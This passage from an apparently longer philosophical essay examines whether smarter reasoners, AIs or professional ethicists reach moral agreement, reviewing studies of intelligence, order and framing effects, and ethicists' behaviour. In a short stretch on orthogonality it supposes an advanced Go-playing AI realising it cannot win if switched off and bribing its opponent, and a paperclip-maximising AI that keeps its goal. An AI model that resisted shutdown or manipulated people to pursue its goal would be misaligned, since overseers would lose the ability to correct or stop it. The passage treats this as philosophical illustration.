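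The agreement also leaves out act consequentialism, on which the right act is the one with the best results in the particular case. In the earlier example, a doctor could kill one patient and use the organs to save five. If everyone accepted a principle that allowed this, people would be afraid to go to hospital, so rule consequentialists can forbid it. An act consequentialist has to approve if the doctor is certain to keep it secret and nothing else would go wrong. The agreement therefore excludes Moore, who thought our only duty was to produce as much good as possible. Parfit's argument also leaves out virtue ethics, which was the most popular of the three options in 2020.

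Parfit made it more plausible that some disputes between moral theories are shallower than two centuries of argument would suggest, though he did not show that moral philosophers agree. A better reasoner might find more hidden agreement between theories.

### Predictions about better reasoners

Perhaps human philosophers are not clever enough. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill quote Bostrom's speculation that the human brain is unsuited to philosophy. Bostrom compares the most celebrated philosophers to "dogs walking on their hind legs", who can only just do philosophy at all.

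If Bostrom is right, disagreement among humans is weak evidence of what better thinkers could know, just as dogs' inability to do algebra doesn't show that algebra is unknowable. But his suggestion would also make human agreement weaker evidence, and it gives no reason to think that more intelligent beings could know moral truths.

Chalmers discusses an argument for a similar view by the philosopher Peter van Inwagen. Van Inwagen argues that humans can't be far above the level of intelligence needed to answer the big questions, because philosophers have made so little progress on them. He adds that it would be a coincidence if we were exactly at that level, so we are probably below it. Chalmers is not convinced, because the same coincidence seems to have happened in science and mathematics, where humans are only just intelligent enough to solve a vast range of problems. He thinks it is an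 open question whether humans could answer the big questions unaided, and suggests that if they can't, more intelligent artificial beings might.

Chalmers is inclined to think that an ideal reasoner who knew all the fundamental empirical truths could work out every other truth, including philosophical ones. But he allows that this may be too optimistic, and that the reasoner may also have to know some fundamental moral principles at the start. In that case, even ideal reasoning might not reveal those principles.

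Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether people with very advanced AI advisers would come to agree about ethics. They accept that much apparent moral disagreement comes from factual disputes, such as what would happen if a country legalized euthanasia, or from mistakes in reasoning that people would admit if shown them. AI should be good at removing both. They don't estimate how much disagreement would be left, but the footbridge case suggests that it would not be negligible, because philosophers still disagree about the case even when given all the relevant facts.

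Nearly everyone wants health, wealth and freedom, but Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that these things are useful for almost any purpose, so this agreement may not mean that people's values are close. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied desires matter will both want a cure for malaria. They might begin to disagree once technology allowed them to create exactly the kind of life each considered best.

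The two philosophers also think that people have done very little moral reflection so far. People might agree now only for that reason, and their views could move further apart with more reflection. Similarly, two people who start at the same place and each walk ten metres can end up at most twenty metres apart, but if they each walk a hundred miles, they could end up two hundred miles apart.

The comparison with walkers assumes that nothing guides them. If both could see the same summit and were trying to reach it, they would get closer together as they walked. So the comparison shows that agreement today is weak evidence of agreement later, but not that further reflection would drive people apart.

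Moorhouse and MacAskill expect divergence mainly because ethics has many "free parameters", or details that a general theory leaves open. Suppose two AIs agree that only pleasure matters, and they have enough computing power to give digital minds either one hour of ecstasy or 1,000 hours of mild contentment. One AI thinks an hour of ecstasy is worth 500 hours of contentment, so it chooses contentment. The other thinks it is worth 2,000, so it chooses ecstasy. They disagree about how to use all their computing power, even though they accept the same theory and have the same facts.

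People can also reflect in different ways, such as by giving more or less weight to their first intuitions or to simplicity. The weights in the computer models of reflective equilibrium represented choices of this kind. If moral truth depends on attitudes, Moorhouse and MacAskill see no reason why people who started with different intuitions and methods should settle on the same choices in every case.

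Their standard of agreement is demanding, because they want to know whether people would agree closely enough to create a future that is nearly as good as possible. Two AIs could know a great deal about morality without agreeing on every detail. For example, they could disagree about how much ecstasy is worth and still both know that factory farming is wrong.

They think agreement is more likely if moral realism is true, since something could then lead thinkers with different starting points to the same view. For example, the arguments for the correct view might be stronger than those for its rivals, or people might come to see that an experience is valuable by having it. They add that even people who knew the correct view might not act on it.

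Non-naturalists need an extra assumption to expect better reasoners to agree about morality. Moral facts that cause nothing can't cause anyone to believe them, so realism makes agreement more likely only if thinkers have some form of insight into these facts. A realist who denies that thinkers have such insight should expect better reasoners to disagree about as much as an anti-realist would.

### What future agreement would show

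Moorhouse and MacAskill describe three possible outcomes of reflection under good conditions. There might be almost no agreement, humans might agree with one another but not with AIs or aliens, or a large share of humans, AIs and aliens might agree. They consider the second outcome less likely than people often assume, because what humans have in common seems too vague to settle so many details.

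The third outcome would be the best evidence for realists who believe in moral insight, particularly if the reasoners started far apart and agreed more as they became more able. The evidence would be stronger if they agreed about questions that divide philosophers now, and if their answers were unwelcome or useless to them. Agreement would be much weaker evidence if it came from shared training data or a common preference for simple theories.

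If humans agreed only with other humans, this would suggest that reflection brings out attitudes that humans share. A realist could say that humans have an insight that others lack, but aliens who agreed with one another could say the same about themselves.

Sceptics about moral insight should predict that AI will resolve factual disputes and correct bad arguments but leave basic moral premises as contested as before. If thinkers far more able than Parfit still disagreed about the woman on the rock, it would be hard to keep blaming such disagreement on bias, inexperience or the limits of the human brain.

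That outcome would not show that there are no moral facts. *An Alternative to Relativism* defends what it calls divergentism, the view that moral claims can be true for everyone even though thinkers with no cognitive shortcomings might permanently disagree about them. If two such thinkers disagreed about whether it is wrong to eat hens, at least one would be mistaken, and no increase in intelligence would reveal which.

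## Intelligence and moral judgment in the general population

Some philosophers think that intelligence and moral thinking can't be separated, so a very intelligent AI would almost certainly be good at moral thinking. If they are right, we might expect more intelligent people to have better moral judgment too.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, imagine a vastly improved version of the Go program AlphaGo that threatens humanity because it wants to win. To be that dangerous, it would have to realize that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that it could bribe its opponent to lose. They ask why a system with such thoughts couldn't also realize that stabbing its opponent would hurt, or that some things matter more than Go. An adult playing chess with a small child may see that winning isn't the point, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon expect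 any general intelligence to be able to step back from its goals in this way.

This is a good reason to think such a system could consider moral questions, but not that it would answer them correctly. For example, it could reflect at length on whether hens matter more than Go and conclude that they don't.

In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, Railton (2020) explores the idea that general intelligence and sensitivity to ethically relevant features have a common root. Infants have to work out other people's goals and beliefs to predict what those people will do, and by three or four, children question rules that they think are unfair or harmful. Railton also cites research on psychopaths, who tend to have trouble paying attention, controlling impulses and foreseeing bad outcomes, even for themselves. If intelligence and moral sensitivity do share a root, an AI might be unable to lose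 its moral sensitivity without losing other abilities.

But a single problem in a psychopath's development could damage moral sensitivity and self-control separately. *Intelligence and Moral Development* (2025), a review of research since 1941, also describes people who suffered damage to the front of the brain before 16 months of age. They had normal language and intelligence but never acquired moral rules. In humans, then, moral learning seems to require more than general intelligence.

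Dung's reply to both arguments is that an AI that cares only about paperclips would have no reason to adopt a better goal, because it would then make fewer paperclips. This leaves open whether the AI would know that its goal was bad. Dung mentions some evidence that it would from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who points out that very few great scientists supported the Nazis and that most of the outstanding ones soon left Germany and Austria. However, the Nazis dismissed Jewish academics in 1933, so many scientists had to leave regardless of their moral insight. Studies that measure intelligence directly are a better test.

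### Tests of moral reasoning

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg asked people about dilemmas such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his dying wife, and scored their reasons rather than their verdicts. An appeal to the law scores higher than a worry that the man will go to prison, and an appeal to a universal right to life scores higher still. The Defining Issues Test, a later questionnaire, asks people which considerations of this kind matter most.

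Studies of intelligence and moral reasoning have had mixed results. According to *Intelligence and Moral Development*, academically able students tend to score higher on the Defining Issues Test, but ability does not predict scores consistently. In a 1956 study by Shumsky, older children of average intelligence did better than younger, highly intelligent ones on two of four measures, which suggests that experience matters too. Beißert and Hasselhorn found no correlation between intelligence and moral reasoning in 129 German children aged six to eight. Much of this research is weak because researchers treated children in gifted programmes as the most intelligent.

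Even a strong correlation between intelligence and these scores would show only that intelligent people are better at giving or recognizing sophisticated reasons. Two people could both appeal to universal principles, get equally high scores and disagree about whether to steal the drug. Better readers may also find the more abstract considerations easier to understand, whether or not they judge better. And the scoring assumes that a universal principle is a better reason than loyalty to one's wife, which some moral philosophers would deny.

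### Reflection and utilitarian answers

Another line of research uses sacrificial dilemmas like the trolley cases, in which harming one person would save several. Psychologists call accepting the harm "utilitarian". Joshua Greene thinks people accept it when reasoning about harms and benefits overrides their emotional alarm at harming someone.

Psychologists often use the Cognitive Reflection Test to measure how readily people reason. In a typical question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

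*Bright mind, moral mind?* (Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues, 2019) lists several correlations between scores on this test and utilitarian answers. Greene and two colleagues found a correlation of 0.39 in a sample of only 41 people. Larger samples of 269, 246 and 316 people gave 0.15, 0.00 and 0.08. The average of all four, weighted by sample size, is about 0.09, which would account for less than 1% of the variation in people's answers. Experiments have been no more consistent. In one experiment with 91 people, taking the test first made participants more likely to give utilitarian answers, but a replication with 297 people found no such effect.

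Bostyn and colleagues then measured intelligence itself in three studies with a total of 675 people. Two studies used 45 timed logic problems, and the third used a vocabulary test. The overall correlation between intelligence and utilitarian answers was −0.02. The researchers suggest that any link between reflection and utilitarian answers comes from people's willingness to think hard, not their ability to do so. If so, that link is little evidence of how greater intelligence would affect moral judgment.

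One difficulty with all these studies is that people can accept a sacrifice because they have weighed it carefully or because they don't much mind hurting others. Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues (2020), in *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures*, separated these two causes by adding dilemmas in which the harm achieves little. For example, they asked whether it is acceptable to sacrifice animals in experiments that could lead to a life-saving drug, and also whether it is acceptable for a cosmetic that keeps skin smooth. The method gives each person two scores:

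U = share of harms rejected when the benefit is small − share rejected when it is large

D = share of harms rejected when the benefit is large / (1 − U)

U measures how much the benefits affect a person's answers, and D measures aversion to harm. Suppose Clara rejects 90% of harms with small benefits and 40% of those with large ones. Her U is 0.5 and her D is 0.8. Dan rejects 50% and 40% respectively, so his U is 0.1 and his D is about 0.44. They look equally utilitarian on the usual dilemmas because both reject 40% of the harms with large benefits. But Clara strongly dislikes harm and weighs it against the benefits, while Dan dislikes harm less and hardly considers the benefits.

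Patil and colleagues ran eight studies with 4,204 people, measuring reasoning with puzzles, planning tasks and questionnaires about how people like to think. In the first two, which used ordinary dilemmas, the pooled link between reasoning and utilitarian answers was not statistically significant. In the five that used the two scores, people who reasoned better or liked reasoning more had a higher U on average, and reasoning was unrelated to D. So the link is probably real, and it doesn't seem to come from callousness. In *Cognitive Reflection Drives Utilitarian Judgment in Self-Sacrificial and Other-Sacrificial Dilemmas*, Simpson (2024) argues that the link also holds when the person to be sacrificed is oneself, which callousness would not explain.

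Reflection can also push people away from utilitarian answers. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* found that people who thought about their reasons paid more attention to rules against harming others. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of this research, concludes that the evidence linking reflection to utilitarian answers is much less consistent than it appears from the studies psychologists usually cite.

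### Why a utilitarian answer is not a correct answer

Arithmetic can confirm the price of the ball, but researchers have no comparable way to check answers to the dilemmas. If it is right to kill one person to save five, then a link between reflection and utilitarian answers would mean that reflection helps people find the truth. If Ross is right that a duty not to harm people can outweigh a greater good, the same link could mean that reflection leads people to the wrong answer. Researchers who scored the utilitarian answer as better would be assuming that it is correct, so they could not use the result as evidence that intelligence improves moral knowledge. Under that scoring, most of the philosophers who answered the footbridge question in 2020 would have got it wrong.

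Financial forecasts can be checked against what later happened, so we can tell whose judgment was better. *Looking on the (B)right side of life* (2023) compared people's expectations for their finances with the actual outcomes every year for a decade. The people with the highest cognitive ability were 22% more likely to be realistic than those with the lowest, and about 35% less likely to be too optimistic.

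One could reply that a view deserves more trust if people reach it by reflection. Patil and colleagues similarly say that utilitarian judgments call for less scepticism if they come from thinking about how to reduce suffering impartially. That is reasonable, since judgments reached this way don't come from callousness, which almost every moral theory treats as a source of error. But ruling out callousness doesn't show that people's premises are true, for example that five deaths are worse than one killing.

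It is also doubtful that these answers show support for utilitarianism, the view that we should do as much good as possible for everyone. Kahane (2015), in *Sidetracked by trolleys*, argues that ordinary people who accept a sacrifice don't share this outlook, and that common-sense moral ideas explain their answers better.

### Impartiality and other moral views

If de Lazari-Radek and Singer are right that reason supports impartial benevolence, more intelligent people should be more impartial. Some evidence fits this prediction. *Intelligent individuals tend to value self-directedness and benevolence, study finds* (Hedrih, 2024) reports on a study of over 15,000 Australian adults. More intelligent participants tended to put more value on benevolence and universalism, which includes concern for the welfare of all people, and less on tradition and conformity.

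However, Zakharin and Bates (2025), in *Higher cognitive ability linked to weaker moral foundations in UK adults*, found that people with higher cognitive ability tended to endorse all the moral concerns on a questionnaire less strongly, not just the traditional ones. Their two studies, with 1,320 people, covered concerns including care, equality, loyalty and purity. PsyPost's *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds* notes that the data can't show which causes which. For example, people who distrust strong moral intuitions may be drawn to intellectual work.

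Both studies measured what people value, but neither tested whether those values are correct. A universalist will think the higher-scoring Australians were closer to the moral truth, while a traditionalist will think they were further from it.

In a study of 3,291 middle-aged parents in Minnesota, more schooling strengthened the link between intelligence and less traditional moral views, according to PsyPost's *Intelligence predicts progressive views but only after college* (2026). Perhaps universities give intelligent people better arguments. But intelligent people may also be quicker to absorb the opinions common around them, which could make them more traditional in a seminary.

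Intelligence may also help people defend the side they are already on. Leiter, as we saw, thinks clever philosophers can build an impressive case for almost any moral theory. *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war* models something similar in ordinary people. The model assumes that liberals rely more exclusively than conservatives on certain kinds of argument, such as those about harm and fairness. People have to understand an argument to tell what kind it is, so the model predicts that greater ability makes people, especially liberals, more likely to support policies that these arguments favour. On this account, ability helps people find opinions that fit their values without testing the values themselves.

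### Cooperation

More intelligent people may also cooperate more, but an intelligent person can have selfish reasons to do so. Suppose two players each get 3 points a round if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat, while a player who cheats a cooperative partner gets 5. After each round there is a probability p that the game continues. If one player cooperates until the other cheats and never again after that, the other player can expect these totals:

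always cooperating: 3 / (1 − p)

always cheating: 5 + p / (1 − p)

Cooperating earns at least as many points on average as cheating when p, the chance of another round, is 0.5 or more. If p is 0.9, cooperating earns an average of 30 points and cheating earns 14. A player who cares only about points and thinks cheating is acceptable will cooperate if he can plan far enough ahead. Greater cooperation in repeated games would therefore be evidence of strategic skill, not of moral knowledge.

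Research on trust fits this explanation. PsyPost's *Intelligence makes people more trusting but early hardship cuts this benefit* reports that people with higher cognitive ability were more likely to trust others, but the link was about half as strong among those who had a disadvantaged childhood. The University of Bath's *Childhood disadvantage can limit the social benefits of intelligence later in life* adds that the link was much weaker in poorer countries. Intelligent people may simply be better at learning whether trusting others benefits them where they live.

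Charitable giving is harder to explain as strategic behavior. Men who scored one standard deviation higher on military aptitude tests were 40% more likely to give to charity, according to PsyPost's *Intelligence predicts prosocial behaviors like voting and charitable giving*. Women showed a similar pattern. This is some evidence that more intelligent people behave more generously, but giving is an imperfect measure of moral knowledge, because people can know they should give and not do it, or give to a cause that does no good.

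### Minds far outside the human range

If ordinary differences in intelligence strongly affected whether people grasp disputed moral premises, we would expect more intelligent people to agree with one another much more than other people do. The weak and conflicting correlations in these studies give little sign of this, although none of the studies measured whether people's beliefs about such premises were correct.

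That doesn't rule out a large effect at much higher levels of intelligence. If disputed moral truths were as far beyond us as algebra is beyond dogs, the most intelligent people would be no better at recognizing them than anyone else, and a study of human beings would find no effect.

A positive correlation among humans would be just as hard to extend to other minds. Intelligence might help people understand an argument about fairness but make no difference once they fully understand it. Nearly all people, whatever their intelligence, can suffer, grew up in someone's care and depend on others, and these similarities may matter. Psychopaths may be poor planners because of how human brains develop, and an AI could plan well without anything like a normal childhood. Railton thinks an AI could learn to represent other people's feelings without sharing them, but we can't learn from human studies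 whether it would then give those feelings the right weight.

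## Whether professional ethicists judge and behave better

Professional ethicists have practiced moral reasoning for years, unlike most people in studies of intelligence. They know the main arguments on each side, their colleagues look for flaws in their work, and they have time to think. If careful reasoning gives people access to moral truth, ethicists should show some benefit. They disagree about general theories, but they could still judge particular cases better than other people do, and they might also behave better.

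### The case for moral expertise

In 1972 Peter Singer argued that moral philosophers have advantages in working out what is right. Their training helps them notice bad arguments, they understand moral concepts, and they can spend whole days gathering facts and thinking, which a nurse or a bus driver can't. He claimed that someone with these advantages would reach well-founded conclusions more often than someone without them, though he didn't think philosophers were infallible.

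These advantages mostly help with inference and correcting errors. Other philosophers make a bolder claim about intuitions. Steven Hales, quoted by Wesley Buckwalter, holds that professional philosophers' intuitions are "much more reliable" than those of inexperienced students or the general public. Buckwalter compares this to asking builders for advice about a building.

Psychologists' experiments had shown that irrelevant details, such as the order of the cases, affect people's moral intuitions. But Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) point out in *Moral intuitions* that most of the participants were students. Philosophers replied to the psychologists that moral philosophy relies on the intuitions of experts, which such details are much less likely to affect. This reply is known as the expertise defence.

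In *Are philosophers expert intuiters?* (2010), Weinberg, Gonnerman and colleagues object that nobody had shown that philosophical training protects people from these mistakes. They add that people are generally poor at guessing who will become an expert and in what conditions. Practice works best with clear feedback, which moral judgments seldom get. Forty years of practice might therefore make an ethicist more confident but no more accurate.

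### Verdicts that depend on the order of the cases

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested the expertise defence directly in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012). They gave philosophers, other academics and non-academics pairs of similar cases in varying order. One pair was the two trolley cases, flipping the switch and pushing the man. Another pair was snatching a life vest from a drowning person and failing to offer one.

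The order of the cases affected philosophers about as much as it affected everyone else. Among philosophers, 73% rated pushing the man and flipping the switch as equally good or bad when the pushing case came first, but only 54% did when the switch case came first. The figures were 71% and 55% among other academics, and 75% and 50% among 91 philosophers with a doctorate and a background in ethics. People who had just condemned pushing the man tended to condemn flipping the switch too, but people who had just accepted flipping the switch usually still condemned the push.

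The order also seemed to affect which principles philosophers accepted. According to the doctrine of double effect, it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good result than as a side effect of achieving it. This would explain why pushing the man is worse, since his body stops the trolley, whereas the death of the person on the side track is a side effect. In Schwitzgebel's *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement of the Famous "Doctrine of the Double Effect"* (2012), 62% of the philosophers who saw the switch case first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw the push first. Schwitzgebel suspects that the order influenced some philosophers' verdicts, and that they then chose a principle to justify those verdicts.

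That would be a problem for reflective equilibrium, because real philosophers, like the simulated people in Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model, might end up with different principles just because they met the cases in a different order. However, Schwitzgebel and Cushman did not replicate this effect in their second study, where 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing the switch case first and 62% after seeing the other case first. Few participants were in the same conditions as before, so the two results don't flatly contradict each other, but the effect on principles is much less certain than the effect on verdicts.

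The second study gave philosophers a better chance to use their expertise. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and imagine other versions of each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants spent about twice as long as the others on the trolley cases, with a median of 98 seconds on the first case compared with 49.

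The order of the cases still mattered. Across all participants, 45% rated the push and the switch equally when the push came first, compared with 24% when the switch came first. Neither philosophical training nor the instruction to reflect detectably changed the size of this effect, although the study was large enough to detect quite small differences. Participants who reflected were, however, less likely to rate the two acts equally.

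Forty percent of the philosophers said they had held a stable opinion about the trolley cases before the study. They could have simply recalled that opinion, but the order of the cases affected them no less than the rest. The same was true of the 20% who considered themselves experts on these cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman were surprised by this. They still think the effect must vanish at some level of expertise, but they haven't found that level.

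### Different words for the same choice

The 2015 study also tested whether wording affects philosophers. In one case, a disease will kill 800 people unless the authorities act. Some participants read that one programme will save 200 people for certain, while the other has a one in four chance of saving everyone and a three in four chance of saving nobody. Other participants read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, with 600 people dying for certain under the first, and a one in four chance of no deaths and a three in four chance of 800 under the second.

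The two descriptions are equivalent, but they produced very different answers. When philosophers saw their first case of this kind, 32% chose the gamble if the description was about saving people, and 79% chose it if the description was about deaths. The figures for other academics were 43% and 83%, so the wording affected philosophers' answers at least as much.

The answers may be more reasonable than they look, but differences in how people read the wording probably don't fully explain them. Some people may take "200 will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be, and "600 will die" to mean that at least 600 will. The certain option would then really be better under the first description. But people should have read the words the same way in a second case. Instead, their second answers moved towards what people chose under the opposite wording, as if influenced by their first. Experts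 who knew this famous example would also be unlikely to misread it.

Tobia and colleagues tested a different change of wording. They asked 62 philosophers and 40 students about a traveller who finds soldiers about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to free the rest if the traveller shoots one villager. Some participants read that they were the traveller, and others that the traveller was a man called Jim. All the participants then said whether the traveller was morally obliged to shoot. The researchers also asked 49 philosophers whether a bystander may divert a trolley, and compared their answers with those of students in an earlier study.

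| Share answering yes | "You" | Someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Obliged to shoot: students | 19% | 53% |
| Obliged to shoot: philosophers | 36% | 9% |
| May divert the trolley: students | 65% | 90% |
| May divert the trolley: philosophers | 89% | 64% |

Students were more likely to say that Jim was obligated to shoot than that they themselves were, while philosophers showed the opposite pattern. If everything else is the same, the obligation shouldn't depend on whether the traveller is you or Jim. Tobia and colleagues consider that philosophers may think they have better motives than Jim, but reply that a defender of expertise would then have to show that philosophers' motives really are better.

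But the samples were small, and later work casts doubt on the result. Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested five biases in a large online study of moral philosophers and laypeople, and found no sign in either group that judgments depended on who the case was about. They also mention another failed replication. There is much better evidence that judgments are affected by the order in which cases are presented and by whether the same outcome is described as lives saved or lives lost.

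Horvath and Wiegmann also found a case in which ethicists seemed to do better than laypeople. A man on a pier sees a shark swimming towards five swimmers. He can draw it away by making a noise, but it will then kill a fisherman. The researchers asked whether he should make a noise, "which will result in" the five being saved in one version and the fisherman being killed in the other. The wording significantly affected laypeople's answers but not ethicists'. The wording of the disease case still affected ethicists' answers.

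This is only weak evidence of expertise. Averaged across all five biases, the effect was smaller for ethicists than for laypeople, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a discussion of the results, Wiegmann conceded that the effect of the shark question on laypeople would not be significant after a correction for testing several biases at once, though he expects it to hold up. He and Horvath also note that nobody could have predicted without testing which biases ethicists would resist. A defender of expertise would therefore have to test each bias separately rather than claim that philosophers' intuitions are better in general.

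Personality may also affect experts' judgments. Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011), in *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, tested whether expertise removes the influence of personality on views about free will. Extraversion still predicted some of the experts' intuitions. This doesn't show whether the extraverts or the introverts are wrong, but being outgoing doesn't obviously make someone better at judging when people are responsible for what they do.

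### Why changing answers are a sign of error

Among the 99 philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 study who specialized in ethics, 26% rated the acts in the two trolley cases equally when the switch case came first, compared with 56% when it came second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman assigned the order at random, so the two groups should otherwise have been alike. If these figures are typical, at least 30 in every 100 ethicists would give a different answer if they saw the cases in a different order. Since the two acts either are equally bad or aren't, each of those 30 would be wrong in one of the two orders, whichever answer is correct.

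Scoring people's moral judgments usually means assuming that some moral view is true, as with the utilitarian answers in earlier studies of intelligence. Testing for order effects requires only the assumption that the order in which someone reads about two acts doesn't affect how bad they are. *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?* similarly argues that there would be serious worries about the foundations of moral philosophy if intuitions were influenced by factors clearly irrelevant to whether an act is permissible.

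One objection is that people might learn something from the first case. A student who has never thought about using someone as a means might see why that matters after reading about the push, and reasonably apply it to the switch. This is less plausible for ethicists, who already know both cases, and it doesn't apply to two descriptions of the same disease.

These results don't justify rejecting all moral intuitions. What people have just seen also affects what they see next, and they don't conclude that eyesight is worthless. How much to worry depends on how large and common such effects are, and most of the evidence concerns a few difficult cases. No one has shown that reading about something worse first would lead ethicists to approve of torturing people for fun. But people would most want an expert's opinion on disputed cases.

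The test can also reveal unreliable judgments but can't show that stable ones are correct, since a bigot's verdicts may be perfectly stable. A more intelligent reasoner might avoid the mistakes that Schwitzgebel and Cushman found, but its answers could still all be wrong.

### How ethicists behave

Martin Heidegger, one of the most influential philosophers of the twentieth century, supported the Nazis, but anecdotes like this can't show whether studying ethics improves people. Schwitzgebel and the philosopher Joshua Rust therefore set out to measure whether it does. *The Behavior of Ethicists* (2014) reviews 18 measures, mostly of ordinary conduct.

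The best-known result concerns relatively obscure philosophy books that were off the shelf in leading British and American libraries. Of the ethics books, 8.5% were missing or more than a year overdue, compared with 5.7% of the others. But nobody knows who had the books, and students may have taken some of them.

According to voting records from five American states, ethicists, other philosophers and professors in other subjects all voted about 1.1 times a year. At conferences, people in ethics sessions were as likely as people in other sessions to talk during the presentation and to leave their cups behind. The researchers also sent professors over 3,000 emails that appeared to come from students, and counted the replies.

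For *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014), the two philosophers surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments about their moral views and their own behaviour. The table combines some of their answers with the results of the email test:

| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replied to the student's email | 62% | 59% | 58% |
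| No contact with their mother for over 30 days | 10% | 11% | 8% |
| Gave blood in 2008 or 2009, if eligible | 13% | 14% | 10% |
| Gave at least 3% of their income to charity | 66% | 42% | 63% |
| Consider regularly eating mammals bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate a mammal at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |

Ethicists don't stand out as better or worse. They reported giving more to charity than other philosophers, but about as much as professors in other departments. People may exaggerate their good deeds, however. According to BioEdge (2025), professors who claimed to answer at least 98% of students' emails answered only about 64% of test messages. The researchers also told half of the people they surveyed that they would donate $10 to charity for each reply, but this made no difference to how many ethicists replied.

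Schwitzgebel and Rust combined 17 of the measures to look for a difference that might be too small to show up in any single one. Ethicists fell short of the standard in 20.8% of 8,477 observations, and other philosophers in 21.1% of 9,568. Some of these standards are debatable, and the list omits much that matters, such as whether people are gentle with their children. But if studying ethics made people much better in general, some sign of it should have appeared in the combined results.

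Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries in 2019. Again, ethicists behaved no better than other professors on nearly all the issues. On some, they and other philosophers held more lenient views than professors in other subjects, so the stricter attitudes of American ethicists may not be a general result of studying ethics. Meat was the exception, as German-speaking ethicists were more likely than others to condemn eating it and reported eating less of it. Even so, the American and European samples differed much more than ethicists and their colleagues did, so where and when someone lived seems to have influenced their diet more than whether they studied ethics.

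### Knowing what is right and doing it

These studies would count strongly against moral expertise only if people who know what is right usually do it. In an earlier version of their paper, *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011), Schwitzgebel and Rust describe four possibilities. Reflection might reveal moral truths and improve behaviour. It might reveal moral truths that people then fail to act on. It might change neither beliefs nor behaviour. Or it might mainly help people find excuses for what they were going to do anyway.

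The results are evidence against the idea that reflection greatly improves behaviour, but they don't rule out moral discoveries that people fail to act on. American ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to consider eating mammals bad, but not much less likely to have eaten one at their last evening meal. If eating meat is wrong, many of them may know that and eat it anyway out of weakness of will, just as doctors who smoke know that smoking is dangerous.

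This pattern also counts against the idea that ethicists' opinions are only excuses. Someone looking for an excuse to eat meat wouldn't conclude that eating it is wrong. But excuses may matter more on other issues. Schwitzgebel and Rust found mixed results on whether ethicists live by their own principles. The link between opinion and behaviour was stronger for ethicists than for the other groups on voting, but weaker on charity.

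The difference in opinion would be evidence of knowledge if eating meat is wrong, but a survey can't establish that. Ethicists read many more arguments for vegetarianism than physicists do, and they spend time with colleagues who find those arguments convincing. People who already worry about animals may also be more likely to study ethics.

Self-selection could also hide a benefit of studying ethics. Perhaps people who find it hard to behave well are drawn to ethics, and studying it brings them up to the average. Schwitzgebel and Rust have to assume this isn't so. Experiments can avoid the problem by randomly assigning people to study ethics or something else.

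In an experiment published in 2020, Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Singer divided 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes into two groups. One group read an article in favour of vegetarianism, could watch a related video, and discussed the subject for 50 minutes. The other did the same for charitable giving. Afterwards, 43% of the first group agreed that it was unethical to eat meat from factory farms, compared with 29% of the second. The researchers also obtained campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. The share of larger purchases that included meat fell from 52% to 45% in the first group and stayed at 52% in the second.

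So teaching about ethics can change behaviour, at least for a while and on one subject. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013) had earlier seen ethicists' behaviour as a challenge to the view that reasoning has much power over people's moral opinions and conduct. The class is a reason to be less pessimistic about that power, though the researchers couldn't tell whether the students responded to the argument, the video or the discussion.

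But the experiment doesn't show that the students came closer to the truth when they changed their minds. A skilful lesson in favour of eating meat might have led them to buy more of it. The lesson they received may have worked by teaching them how chickens live on factory farms, in which case it corrected their factual beliefs. If it instead changed their view of how much a chicken's suffering matters, we would need some other reason to think the new view was better.

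### Expertise in argument

Defenders of ethicists can reply that these experiments don't test the kind of judgment ethicists make in their work. People don't usually consult ethicists about runaway trolleys, and ethicists don't normally judge a case in a minute without discussion. A philosopher who writes a book about killing and letting die returns to the same cases for years, changing the details and answering objections. Even the participants whom Schwitzgebel and Cushman told to reflect spent less than two minutes on most cases.

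Slow work with critics should remove some of the mistakes in quick answers, including those caused by the order in which cases are presented. But many of the participants had already done this slow work, and their familiarity with the cases didn't help. Philosophers also use quick verdicts on strange cases, such as the doctor who could kill one patient to save five, as evidence in their books. Cases too artificial to test a philosopher's judgment may be too artificial to test a moral theory as well.

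Another reply is that most philosophers were not swayed by the order of the cases. Even if 30 in 100 would change their answer, the other 70 might not, and perhaps they are the real experts. However, someone who resists the effect of order may still be influenced by the wording of the question or by other factors that nobody has tested. The reliable philosophers are also hard to identify, since those who said their opinions were stable were no less affected than the rest.

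The more modest defence is that ethicists are experts in argument rather than in moral verdicts. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite research in which philosophers did better than others on the Cognitive Reflection Test, and philosophy graduate students were much better than schoolteachers and other groups at evaluating arguments and evidence. An ethicist can show that a principle has a consequence its supporters hadn't noticed, or that a popular argument uses the same word in two senses. This could be very useful to a hospital even if the ethicist's moral intuitions were no better than a surgeon's.

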